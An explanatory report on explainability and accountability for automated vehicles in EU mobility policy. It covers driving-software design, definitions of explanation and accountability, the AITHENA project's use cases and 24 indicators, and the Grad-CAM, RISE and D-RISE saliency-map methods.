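# Trustworthy, explainable and accountable AI for cooperative, connected and automated mobility

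## What it means to explain an automated vehicle's actions and to answer for them

Cooperative, connected and automated mobility (CCAM) is the European Union's term for road transport in which vehicles drive themselves, wholly or in part, and exchange information with other vehicles, roadside equipment and traffic managers. The term comes from policy on connected cars. In November 2016 the European Commission adopted a strategy on cooperative intelligent transport systems, which let road users and traffic managers share information digitally and coordinate their actions. The Commission called the strategy a milestone on the way to CCAM, and it expects cooperation, connectivity and automation to merge completely over time. In March 2019 it adopted a regulation with common specifications for these systems, but the regulation never entered into force because the Council of the European Union,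 which represents the member states' governments, objected.

Much of the software in automated vehicles learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no written rule that explains why a car brakes. Oihana Otaegui, who coordinates the EU-funded research project AITHENA, compares the AI to a black box in *Self-driving technologies need user-friendly AI*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research results service. Information goes in and a decision comes out, but the people on board may not understand what is going on. They might ask why the car did what it did and who has to answer for it, and a good reply to one question can leave the other unanswered.

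### From the sensors to the brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design for driving software as a series of modules, each of which passes its output to the next. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings, while wheel sensors, inertial sensors and a satellite receiver track the car's own motion. A localisation module compares these measurements with a map to estimate where the car is and which way it points. The perception module uses the sensor data to identify objects, their positions and speeds, and the road that is free to drive on. The decision module consists of prediction, which forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds, and planning, which picks a path and speed for the car. The control module converts that path and speed into commands to the steering,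 throttle and brakes.

A CCAM vehicle also receives V2X ("vehicle to everything") messages, which are sent by radio between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks. These messages can report things that no sensor on the car can detect. The software then has to combine them with the map and the car's own measurements. One AITHENA use case does this with a local dynamic map, a running record of everything in the scene.

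In a hypothetical example, a driverless car with one passenger is travelling down a city street at 40 km/h. A delivery van parked at the kerb just before a side road hides a cyclist who is riding out of that road. The car's own sensors detect only the van. On the far corner, a roadside unit, which is a post with a camera and a radio transmitter, detects the cyclist and broadcasts the cyclist's position, direction and speed. The car brakes hard. The passenger lurches forward, the driver behind has to brake too, and a moment later the cyclist comes out from behind the van. The passenger could not see the reason for the braking when it happened, and the data that triggered it came from equipment that the carmaker neither built nor owns.

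Any of the modules can use learned models. These models dominate perception, because deep neural networks recognise objects in images better than older methods do, and they have spread into prediction and planning. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a systematic review by Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), attributes the opacity of these networks to how they store what they have learned, in millions of parameters that are too many and too abstract for a person to read as rules. In a modular car, an engineer can still locate a faulty module without understanding how any network works inside. If the car failed to brake, the engineer could check whether the roadside message arrived, then whether the cyclist appeared in the combined description of the scene, then whether the predicted paths crossed.

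End-to-end models remove some or all of those places. One network turns raw sensor data into a trajectory, or directly into steering and acceleration, and training adjusts the whole network at once to reduce the error in that final output. By 2016 Nvidia had shown that a network could learn to steer from camera images alone, though only on fairly simple roads. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the scale has changed since then. Companies now collect driving data from large fleets and train in two phases. The model first learns to copy good human drivers, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for safe, smooth driving in rare situations that the fleet data barely cover. In 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD). Nebot and Berrio Perez, who view the approach favourably, think it is becoming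 the dominant commercial strategy.

This is awkward for the engineer with the van problem, because the vehicle may have no list of objects with "cyclist" on it, only internal numbers that led to the braking.

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a compromise called "modular end-to-end" models, in which perception, prediction and planning remain distinct parts but are trained together towards a shared objective. These models restore the object list that an engineer can read, but the planning part may work from the network's internal numbers instead. In that case, "cyclist" on the list does not prove that the car braked for the cyclist. Other systems have no explicit perception task, as *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes.

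The newest models add language. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) argues for them on the grounds that a model that goes straight from images to actions offers no principled way to inspect its reasoning. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also presents models with language as more interpretable. Both works favour this family of models, but readable text from a model is not in itself evidence of what caused the vehicle to brake.

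How important an explanation is depends partly on whose job it is to drive. Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a vehicle engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and manages its speed, but the human driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system drives within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for), and the driver may do something else but must be ready to take over. Level 4 needs no human on standby within that domain, and Level 5 is not limited to a domain. Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that human oversight decreases at the higher levels, while people on board can have very little insight into decisions that affect their safety.

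Automation level numbers can be misleading. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can handle a whole city trip, but the driver must monitor it continuously and remains responsible, so some engineers give it the unofficial label "L2++". According to Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, the Dutch authority RDW has granted it provisional EU type approval, the certificate a vehicle type needs before it can be sold. The car in the van scene is a Level 4 vehicle, so nobody on board was responsible for watching the road.

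### What counts as an explanation

These terms have no settled definitions. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome in an intelligible form. It can be text, speech or a picture. Explainability is the degree to which a particular person can get the reasons for a system's output in a form they can use. The definition has to include the person because people differ in what they can understand. A log line with a station number, a timestamp and a confidence value of 0.93 may explain to an engineer why the vehicle braked, but it doesn't explain this to the passenger.

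Omeiza and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean a property of techniques. An interpretable technique is open enough for its intended audience, mostly developers, to understand it directly. A short set of braking rules would qualify. They do not expect laypeople to read even an interpretable model easily, but they note that a plain-language explanation is easier to derive from such a model.

Transparency is broader than explainability and concerns the availability of information about a system in general, including its data, design, limits and behaviour. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, and requires that the information be honest, relevant to the causes of the behaviour, and meaningful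 to the person who receives it. It reserves "explainability" for the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts, whereas most researchers also speak of explaining a model to its developers. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, sets five levels of transparency for each category of stakeholder. In the draft, each level had a yes-or-no test of whether the system demonstrably had the required property.

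Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single decision, such as why the car braked on this street for a reported cyclist. A global explanation covers the model's general behavior, for instance that it brakes for a road user it cannot detect itself whenever the report is recent and the predicted paths cross. The passenger wants a local explanation, but an authority deciding whether thousands of such cars may go on sale needs a global one. Global explanations for end-to-end driving remain scarce, according to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024).

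Explanations also differ in where they come from. Researchers produce a post-hoc explanation by applying a separate method to a model that was not designed to provide explanations. A common example is a saliency map, a heat map over the camera image that marks the parts said to have influenced the output. A built-in explanation comes from parts of the model that help produce the output, such as an object list that the planner uses. Even a flawless saliency map would be of little help in the van scene, since the camera image contained a van and no cyclist. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability published jointly by two international standards bodies, uses much the same divisions. It separates post-hoc methods, both local and global, from inherently interpretable components.

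An explanation can be convincing but false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software whose terms also apply to driving, distinguishes faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, or how convincing people find it. Suppose the car's screen shows "Braking for cyclist", and the passenger sees a cyclist and is satisfied. If the network in fact did not use the roadside message and braked because it misclassified the van's open rear door as a barrier, the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. It would also hide a fault that would return the next time a van stood there with its door open.

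This can easily happen by accident. If developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, the generator learns to produce what sounds right to people, and nothing in that training connects its sentences to the driving model. The same work warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in itself, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was correct.

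People also ask for different kinds of explanation. "Why did you brake?" calls for the factual cause, "Why did you not steer around the van?" for a contrastive explanation, and "What would you have done without the message?" for a counterfactual one. Omeiza and colleagues found in 2021 that most published explanation methods for driving addressed plain "why" questions, and that contrastive and counterfactual explanations were rare. Their rarity makes it harder to assign fault, which often depends on what would have happened otherwise.

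### Answering for the car

Accountability is a relation between parties, so work on the software alone will not create it. The standard analysis comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration who was writing about the institutions of the European Union. He defines accountability in brief as "the obligation to explain and justify conduct", and in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) he breaks it into seven elements: (1) an actor has a relationship with a forum; (2) the actor has an obligation; (3) the obligation is to explain and justify; (4) the conduct to be justified is the actor's own; (5) the forum can ask questions; (6) the forum can pass judgement; and (7) the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. They need only be possible, since the forum may well find that the actor did nothing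 wrong.

Bovens had ministers and agencies in mind, but his scheme applies to vehicles with little change. If the driver behind hits the braking car, an authority can summon the manufacturer, question it and withdraw the approval. The conduct at issue is how the manufacturer tested the car, what training data it used, and why it let a roadside message trigger hard braking without confirmation from the car's own sensors.

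On Bovens's definition, a car cannot be held accountable, because it has no obligations and nothing to lose. Omeiza and colleagues instead describe the vehicle as the party that a stakeholder calls to account. The car can supply evidence for an account that a person or company has to give, and Omeiza and colleagues do say that the vehicle's explanation is meant to help people assign responsibility.

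A system can therefore be explainable without anyone being accountable for it. For example, a trial service might publish a clear and faithful explanation of every braking event on a website, while no authority has the power to question the operator and the operator faces no consequences whatever the explanations reveal. Bovens explicitly says that this kind of openness is not enough for accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum.

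A manufacturer can also be accountable for a vehicle whose actions it cannot explain. For example, a manufacturer might sell a car with an end-to-end network that nobody can interpret, under rules that oblige it to answer to an authority for every serious crash. It cannot say why the network braked, but it can still produce its test results, defend its choice of operating conditions and lose its approval if the defence is poor. Winfield and colleagues hold that accountability is impossible without adequate transparency. The example is consistent with their view, because test results and design records are a form of transparency, but it suggests that a forum can hold a manufacturer to account to some extent without an explanation of the individual decision. That extent is unclear, because a manufacturer that cannot find the cause of a crash has trouble showing that the crash will not happen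 again.

Bovens also describes "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell whom to hold to account. Omeiza and colleagues see the same danger in driving software, where perception, planning and control draw on different contributors and responsibility can be left unassigned. Bovens's remedies are to hold the organisation to account as a single body and leave it to sort out the individuals, to hold the person at the top responsible, to hold every member responsible for the whole, or to judge each individual by their own contribution. For a car that relies only on its own sensors, applying the first remedy to the manufacturer may be enough. The van scene, however, involves at least two organisations, the carmaker and the roadside unit's operator, and perhaps also a network operator and a map supplier. The forum still has to work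 out which of them to hold to account, and which of them pays is a question for liability law.

### Who asks, and how soon

Researchers have drawn up several lists of the people who need explanations. Omeiza and colleagues sort them into end-users and the public, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds car company executives, and *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) adds remote operators, who may have to assist or drive a car from a distance. The table covers six of the most important audiences in the invented scene. Its timings are rough judgements and do not come from a standard.

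| Who asks | What they want to know | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why did the car brake, and is everything all right? | Within seconds |
| Cyclist or driver behind | Has the car detected me, and what will it do next? | In time to react |
| Engineer | Which input or module led to the braking, and would it do so again? | Hours to days |
| Approval authority | How does this type of car treat reports that its own sensors cannot confirm? | Before sale, and again after a serious incident |
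| Crash investigator | What data did the car have at each moment, and what did the software do with them? | Weeks to months, from records of the event itself |
| Court | Did each company or public body do what the law required of it? | Often years |

In CCAM, traffic managers may also want to know whether a whole line of cars will brake each time a roadside unit sends a report.

The audiences differ in their patience and in the material they need. Under the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, bystanders should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and at higher levels the system should give them information about the data it records. Certifiers need at least documents that show how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels they also need the source code and the origin of the training data. Lawyers and expert witnesses use the material available to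 the other groups and may also examine how the company manages quality.

Investigators depend most on records. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, illustrates this with the Molly problem, which Omeiza and colleagues retell. A girl named Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and there are no witnesses. Investigators may have to rely entirely on records of what the car observed and which road rules and signs its software acted on.

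A manufacturer that answers to so many forums faces what Bovens calls "the problem of many eyes". The forums demand different information, apply different criteria and may reach different verdicts on the same conduct. In the van scene, an investigator may find the braking exemplary while the passenger finds it alarming and the driver behind calls it reckless. The manufacturer can fairly give each of them a different amount of detail, but it gets into trouble if the accounts conflict, for instance if the passenger's screen showed "Braking for cyclist" and the log produced in court two years later gives the van door as the cause.

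## How EU-funded projects define trustworthy AI for vehicles

European institutions define trustworthy AI by listing properties that an AI system, and the organisation behind it, should have. Most of these lists derive from the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, independent experts whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

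The group wrote the seven requirements for all kinds of AI, so a carmaker could agree with every one and still not know what to build or measure. Later expert groups worked out some of what the requirements mean for vehicles, and research projects such as AITHENA then had to turn them into tests.

### From general requirements to vehicles

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) turns each requirement into a set of questions that an organisation answers about its own system. Transparency has three parts: traceability, explainability and communication. In the delivery van example, a car brakes for a cyclist whom only a roadside unit has detected. Traceability would mean that someone can later trace the braking to the roadside message and the software version that acted on it. Explainability would mean that the passenger can learn why the car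 braked. Communication would mean that the operator told passengers beforehand that the car sometimes brakes for things nobody on board can see.

Accountability in ALTAI covers auditability and risk management. This is narrower than Bovens's definition, because a company can keep excellent records, manage its risks well and answer every ALTAI question truthfully without any outsider questioning it.

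*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by a separate Commission expert group, makes twenty recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Its idea of fairness covers physical risk as well as biased data. Cyclists and pedestrians are far more exposed in a collision than people inside cars, and the group wanted automated vehicles to help redress that inequality. On this view, a car that protects its passengers by leaving cyclists less room is unfair even if its software detects every cyclist. The group also called for authorities and companies to spell out the obligations of everyone involved in making and running these vehicles, which directly addresses the problem of many hands.

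The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, then applied the ALTAI questions to automated vehicles. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez stress that a vehicle's behaviour depends on several interrelated AI systems, each solving a different kind of problem, so a question such as "Is the system explainable?" is hard to answer with a single yes or no. In the van scene, the perception module might produce an object list that engineers can read, while the network that predicts the cyclist's path remains opaque.

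The headings changed again in the European Commission's *Ethics by design and ethics of use approaches for artificial intelligence*, which gives research projects guidance based partly on the 2019 guidelines. It names six characteristics: human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; well-being; transparency; and accountability and oversight. Oversight is now grouped with accountability instead of agency, and technical robustness and safety have no heading of their own, although safety is the requirement most people would put first for a vehicle.

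AI4CCAM, a three-year EU project that began in January 2023, draws on the Joint Research Centre's report and on confiance.ai, a French programme in which companies and research institutes develop methods for trustworthy AI in critical systems. AI4CCAM focuses on models that predict how pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users will behave in city traffic, and on whether people accept vehicles that use these models. AITHENA has a broader scope, from sensors to traffic management.

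### AITHENA's pillars and checklists

AITHENA ran from November 2022 to October 2025. The research centre Vicomtech coordinated the project, and the other partners included the technical universities in Aachen and Eindhoven and companies such as Siemens and Infineon. They set out to build explainable AI into the development and testing of CCAM functions, and to base their definition of "trustworthy" on the needs of people affected by the technology.

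The partners finalised the project's methodology report, D1.1, in the second half of 2024. According to AITHENA, the methodology evaluates AI under four pillars: fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. *D5.1 Testing and evaluation methodology for AI-driven CCAM systems* (Arnautovic, Bassoumi et al., 2024) briefly defines a slightly different set. It describes explainability as the interpretability of how a model functions and accountability as "responsibilities of AI outputs". Privacy preservation concerns the exposure of sensitive data, and ethics concerns bias and wanted or unwanted behaviour.

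Each of the four chapters in D1.1 opens with a checklist for developers and testers and includes a section on gaps in current knowledge. Many of the checklist items are yes-or-no questions, and each question links to a paragraph with examples or further reading. With an invented checklist for the van scene, a developer might check whether the roadside camera detects children on bicycles as reliably as adults (fairness), whether the passenger can find out why the car braked (transparency), who answers for a false report from the roadside unit (accountability), and how long the operator keeps footage of the cyclist (privacy).

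D1.1 does not set a pass mark because, according to AITHENA, a grade would be difficult to quantify and would vary from one situation to another. The project also considers checklists more appropriate than indicators that cover only algorithms and sensors. It presents the document as a snapshot of the issues between mid-2023 and mid-2024, for others to build on.

There is a case against setting a single pass mark. Suppose a roadside camera misses 2% of adult cyclists and 3% of children. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on the speed limit, how many children use the street, whether the car can detect them in other ways, and how much it would cost to close the gap, so one threshold for all European streets would be arbitrary. A pass mark also gives developers a reason to stop improving once they reach it, and a company could present a passed ethics test as proof that its car is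 safe.

A "yes" on such a checklist carries little information. A team with one page of notes and a team with a full inventory can both say yes when asked whether they have documented their training data. A "no" is much more useful because it identifies something specific that nobody has done. The checklist can therefore help a conscientious team discover what it has overlooked, and if the team writes down its answers, an investigator may later be able to show that it knew about a problem. The checklist gives no basis for ranking two vehicles or for an approval authority to decide whether either is good enough. It also works poorly for a team that would rather not find problems, because the team answers the questions about its own system.

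According to CORDIS's *Project Results*, AITHENA originally planned D1.1 as a reference report that would define key performance indicators for trusted AI. The partners instead defined these indicators in D5.1, which they submitted in January 2024, months before they finalised D1.1. Arnautovic and colleagues refer to D1.1 for the properties that their indicators are supposed to serve, so the partners set the indicators before they had finished describing those properties.

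The project's documents also list different properties. A flyer (AITHENA, 2023) names five pillars, including accuracy. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers the project up to April 2024, lists robustness instead of accuracy. The table compares these lists with the earlier European ones.

| Source | Properties | Form |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | Human agency and oversight; robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability | Questions for self-assessment |
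| Commission expert group on vehicles | Road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability, responsibility | Twenty recommendations |
| European Commission | Human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; well-being; transparency; accountability and oversight | Guidance for research projects |
| AITHENA, flyer | Accuracy, explainability, accountability, privacy, ethics | Statement of aims |
| CORDIS, progress report | Robustness, privacy, explainability, accountability, ethics | Statement of aims |
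| Arnautovic and colleagues, D5.1 | Fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, accuracy and robustness | 24 indicators, most with targets |
| AITHENA, D1.1 | Fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy | Checklists without a pass mark |

"Explainability" in one of AITHENA's lists and "transparency" in another may be different names for the same work. The change from "ethics" to "fairness" matters more, because a car can treat everyone equally and still act unethically. Human oversight and environmental well-being, which the expert group listed as requirements in 2019, are not headings in any of the lists.

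### Four use cases

AITHENA's partners tested their methods in four use cases, one for each stage at which AI affects traffic: perception, situational awareness, decision-making and traffic management. They worked in two cycles, with an evaluation after each. The second use case took up about half of the project's working time.

Use Case 1 covers detecting pedestrians in cities. Arnautovic and colleagues describe a car that must handle an obstacle in front of a pedestrian, conflicting sensor data, a sensor failure or bad weather. The perception system either resolves the conflict or alerts the user and offers a choice of safe mode or manual control, though a passenger in a fully driverless car would not have the manual option. The XAI-Interface, a set of visualisations, shows the explanation methods' results while the system runs. The partners planned to start with recorded, simulated and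 public data and then move to a real vehicle on a proving ground.

These explanations are intended for engineers, vehicle users and certification authorities, but not for pedestrians, whom the use case is meant to protect. Elsewhere in the project, AITHENA also set out to collect the needs and worries of pedestrians and cyclists, among other groups, and reported the results in *D1.2 User group needs report and technical use case definition* (2024).

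Use Case 2 has two parts. The one on collision prediction deals with how to find the dangerous moments in hours of uneventful recordings, and how to justify the choice to a supervisor, before any explanation of the car. The partners proposed a semantic labelling system that starts from a dataset in which people or software have already marked every car and pedestrian. It converts those labels into a graph, a database of objects and the relations between them, and searches the graph with rules that an expert has written. A hypothetical rule would select every scene in which a pedestrian steps into the car's lane less than 15 metres ahead and the car brakes hard. The search uses no learned model, so anyone who asks why a scene is in the test set can read the rule that selected it.

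The other part is about predicting how road users near a robotaxi will move. The partners wanted to build physical constraints into the prediction model to make its forecasts feasible and the model easier for developers to understand. They also worked on timing, because a correct prediction is useless if it arrives too late. Each software component gets a fixed slot in a schedule, based on the longest time it could need to run.

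Use Case 3 covers how a vehicle chooses a manoeuvre. A neural network proposes a path, and a supervising module checks it against explicit rules and can overrule it. Another module estimates how competent the network is in the current situation. The partners chose roundabouts to test this and deliberately kept them out of the network's training data. In another scenario, similar to the van scene, a car slows at a green light because it has received a V2X message about a hidden vehicle running a red light.

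In Use Case 4, the partners study how automated vehicles affect traffic when many are on the road, rather than how an individual car behaves. They describe an automated vehicle's behaviour with a few parameters and simulate traffic with different shares of these vehicles, for example 10%, 20% or 50%. They compare the results with a simulation in which every vehicle behaves as a good human driver would. AITHENA's *D5.2 Report on initial use case evaluation* describes an early test in which a vehicle broke down on a single-lane city street. Automated vehicles that received information from traffic management were more likely to overtake it than those that did not.

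### What the 24 indicators measure

Arnautovic and colleagues define 24 indicators, KPI_01 to KPI_24, and mark which properties each one contributes to. The table lists several of the indicators that bear on explanation, and a few others for comparison.

| Indicator | What it measures | Target |
|---|---|---|
| KPI_05 | Scenarios in which a predicted path breaks physical limits or leaves the drivable area | Zero |
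| KPI_12 | Correlation between the competence estimate and how well the planning network performs | Positive |
| KPI_13 | Whether the competence estimate falls in situations that are rare in the training data | Less presence, less competence |
| KPI_18 | Mean time to collision across the simulated traffic | None: larger is safer, smaller is more efficient |
| KPI_19 | False positive rate of the semantic labelling system | 0.1 |
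| KPI_20 | Accuracy of pedestrian detection | At least 95% |
| KPI_22 | Share of users who find the XAI-Interface helpful | 60% |
| KPI_23 | Documentation and explainable layers | Model and data cards for every deployed model; explainable layers for key models |

The indicators for technical performance are the most exact. KPI_04, for instance, compares a predicted path with the one that a road user really took. If p̂(t) is the predicted position at time step t, p(t) the true position and T the last step, then the average displacement error is

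ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p̂(t) − p(t)‖, summed over t = 1 to T,

and the final displacement error is the distance at the last step alone, ‖p̂(T) − p(T)‖. A forecast for a cyclist that is off by half a metre after one second, one metre after two and three metres after three has an average error of 1.5 metres and a final error of 3 metres. A third measure, the miss rate, counts the scenarios in which the prediction strays too far from the truth. The targets are whatever the best open-source methods achieve at the time of testing. Object detection in the robotaxi work has to reach an F1 score of 0.9. That score combines precision (the share of detections that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the system detects) as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

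The indicators for explanation are looser. KPI_22 requires 60% of users to find the interface helpful, but Arnautovic and colleagues do not specify whether the users are engineers or passengers, what they have to compare the interface with, or how many have to take part, so six out of ten would be enough. A more serious problem is that helpfulness measures plausibility. Users might well find a display that reads "Braking for cyclist" helpful when the car actually braked for a van door.

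KPI_23 checks that model cards, data cards and explainable layers exist. This is easy to verify but doesn't show that the cards are accurate. None of the 24 indicators tests whether an explanation is faithful, which is the largest gap in the list for a project whose central aim was explainable AI.

KPI_12 and KPI_13 come closest to filling it, because they compare what the system reports about itself with how it performs. If the competence estimate drops as the car nears a roundabout, and the network then plans badly there, the supervising module has received accurate information. However, the target is very low. Any positive correlation satisfies KPI_12, even one of 0.05, at which the estimate would account for only 0.25% of the variation in performance, too little for a supervising module to rely on safely.

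Other targets have similar weaknesses. KPI_11 requires the time gap to the vehicle or pedestrian ahead to be greater than zero, which excludes little more than contact. KPI_19 limits false positives but not the number of dangerous scenes that the search misses. Even the limit on false positives is loose when events are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 scenes contain a near miss, a false positive rate of 0.1 in the usual sense allows 99 wrong selections. KPI_20 does not specify what the 95% refers to. Missing a pedestrian in one camera frame out of twenty may be harmless, since the next frame follows within a fraction of a second, but missing one pedestrian in twenty altogether would be disastrous.

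The indicators are also spread unevenly across the properties. Eighteen of the 24 contribute to accuracy and robustness and thirteen to transparency, with some counting towards both, while only one contributes to accountability. None contributes to fairness or privacy, and KPI_06, on the quality of datasets, is listed without a property.

The only accountability indicator is KPI_18, the mean time to collision in simulated traffic. It is a safety measure, and Arnautovic and colleagues do not explain how it would help anyone hold a company to account. Total fuel consumption counts towards transparency. It belongs to Use Case 4, whose simulations, AITHENA argues, make it more transparent to road operators how automated vehicles affect the network. This is a reasonable aim, but it is a different kind of transparency from telling a passenger why the car braked. In ALTAI, fuel consumption would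 fit under environmental well-being, a heading that AITHENA's list lacks.

The list of 44 requirements that accompanies the indicators covers fairness and privacy only slightly better than the indicators do. The partners had to use open datasets with proper anonymisation, to protect privacy, and an open dataset with labelled objects, to keep the test scenarios unbiased. The verification entry for both requirements is "No validation required", yet an open dataset can contain very few wheelchair users, and anonymisation can fail. According to CORDIS, the project's other work on privacy included homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the raw data in one place. None of the 24 indicators measures how well these methods protect data.

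### Who did the evaluating

AITHENA published its final evaluation in a report called D5.3. According to the project's announcement, the report assesses the indicators, discusses limitations and conflicts of the AI, and compares performance across the project's systems. AITHENA concluded that it was ready to contribute its methods to future deployments, which is a much weaker claim than having met all the targets. The announcement gives no value for any indicator, and neither does AITHENA's summary of its final event in Brussels in October 2025, which describes what each team built.

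The evaluators came from inside the project. Virtual Vehicle, an Austrian research centre, led both the report that set the indicators and the first evaluation, and its researcher Bernhard Hillbrand also presented the robotaxi work at the final event. *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development* (Aranjuelo, Arnautovic et al., 2025) describes the algorithms that the project built. At least four of the people who wrote it, Edin Arnautovic, Till Beemelmanns, Michiel Braat and Maren Buermann, also helped to write the test methodology. Nerea Aranjuelo was one of the methodology's two reviewers, and the other came from the FIA, the international motoring federation. The first evaluation concentrated on individual partners' results and left their joint work for D5.3.

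Self-evaluation is normal in research, and nobody else would have known the prototypes well enough to write useful tests so early. The common European evaluation method for CCAM, which another EU project was developing, was also still months from publication when the partners chose their indicators. But people who choose their own targets have little reason to choose ones they might miss, and the loosest targets in D5.1 are in the area where the project hoped to do something new.

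The project's own policy report, *D6.3 Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues, 2025), describes a stricter way to test automated driving systems. The method, developed by a United Nations working party, combines simulation, track tests and road tests with audits and with monitoring after the vehicles enter service. Independent bodies carry out the audits, reviewing the whole life of the system and confirming that the testers followed the standards. An auditor could check whether the partners applied KPI_22 correctly, but only after someone had decided how many users to ask, which users to ask, and how to tell whether the explanation they found helpful was true.

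## Saliency maps for perception

None of AITHENA's 24 indicators tests whether an explanation is faithful, but some of the project's researchers later ran such a test. Their team at RWTH Aachen University, a project partner, computed saliency maps for a detector that combines LiDAR with cameras, then checked whether the detector depended on the areas the maps marked.

If the car in the van scene had braked because its detector mistook the open rear door for a barrier, a faithful saliency map of that detection would highlight the door. The engineer could then start investigating there.

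Object detectors are harder to explain than image classifiers. A classifier gives the whole image one score for a class such as "cyclist", whereas a detector returns a list of detections, each with a class, a confidence and a bounding box. A saliency map for a detector has to explain one detection without mixing in the others, and it should account for the location of the box as well as its label.

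### Three ways to compute a map

The methods need very different amounts of computing. A forward pass is one run of the network from sensor data to detections. A backward pass starts from an output and works back through the network to compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. Developers need backward passes to train the network, but a car doesn't need them to drive.

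Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, uses gradients. It was made for convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each feature map responds to some pattern, for example wheels or foliage. Let y be the score to explain, A_k(i, j) the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z the number of positions. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, its average gradient:

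α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), summed over all positions.

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative results to zero:

S(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k(i, j)), summed over all k.

If the wheel map has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 at some position, and the foliage map has a weight of −0.3 and a value of 2 there, the heat is 0.5 · 4 − 0.3 · 2 = 1.4. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass for each score.

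Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that Grad-CAM works poorly for explaining single detections. In YOLOv3, a widely used detector, one feature map holds many detections, so a saliency map meant to explain the detection of one person also highlighted the other people in the picture.

The second approach is to hide parts of the image at random and see what happens to the score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, take a 7 × 7 grid, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the hidden parts. They avoid masking each pixel separately because there would be far too many possible masks, and because tiny scattered changes can throw a network's score off. With N masks, the value of pixel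 λ is

S(λ) ≈ 1/(N · E[M]) · Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ), summed over i = 1 to N,

where I is the image, M_i the i-th mask, f the network's score and E[M] the average value of the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods into one framework, reads the result more simply: it is the average score when that pixel is visible.

Suppose four masks produce "cyclist" scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The bicycle's front wheel is visible under the first two masks, so its value is the average of their scores, 0.85. A patch of wall is visible under the first and third, so its value is 0.55. With thousands of masks, the irrelevant wall's value would settle near the overall average of 0.5 rather than zero, so only the differences between values within a map are meaningful.

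RISE needs no access to the network's internals, but it needed 4,000 forward passes per image for one of the two classifiers that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko tested and 8,000 for the other. Some of its maps are still noisy, especially when objects differ a lot in size.

D-RISE extends the method to detectors. It works as follows:

1. Choose the detection to explain, called the target.
2. Run the detector on thousands of masked copies of the image.
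3. For each copy, compare every box that the detector proposes with the target, and keep the highest similarity.
4. Add up the masks, each weighted by its similarity.

The similarity between the target t and a proposal j is a product of three factors:

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) · cos(P_t, P_j) · O_j.

IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The cosine compares their class probabilities P, and O_j is the detector's confidence that the proposed box contains any object. If these values are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the similarity is their product, 0.36. One low factor is enough to make the product low, so a box in the right place with the wrong label has a low similarity.

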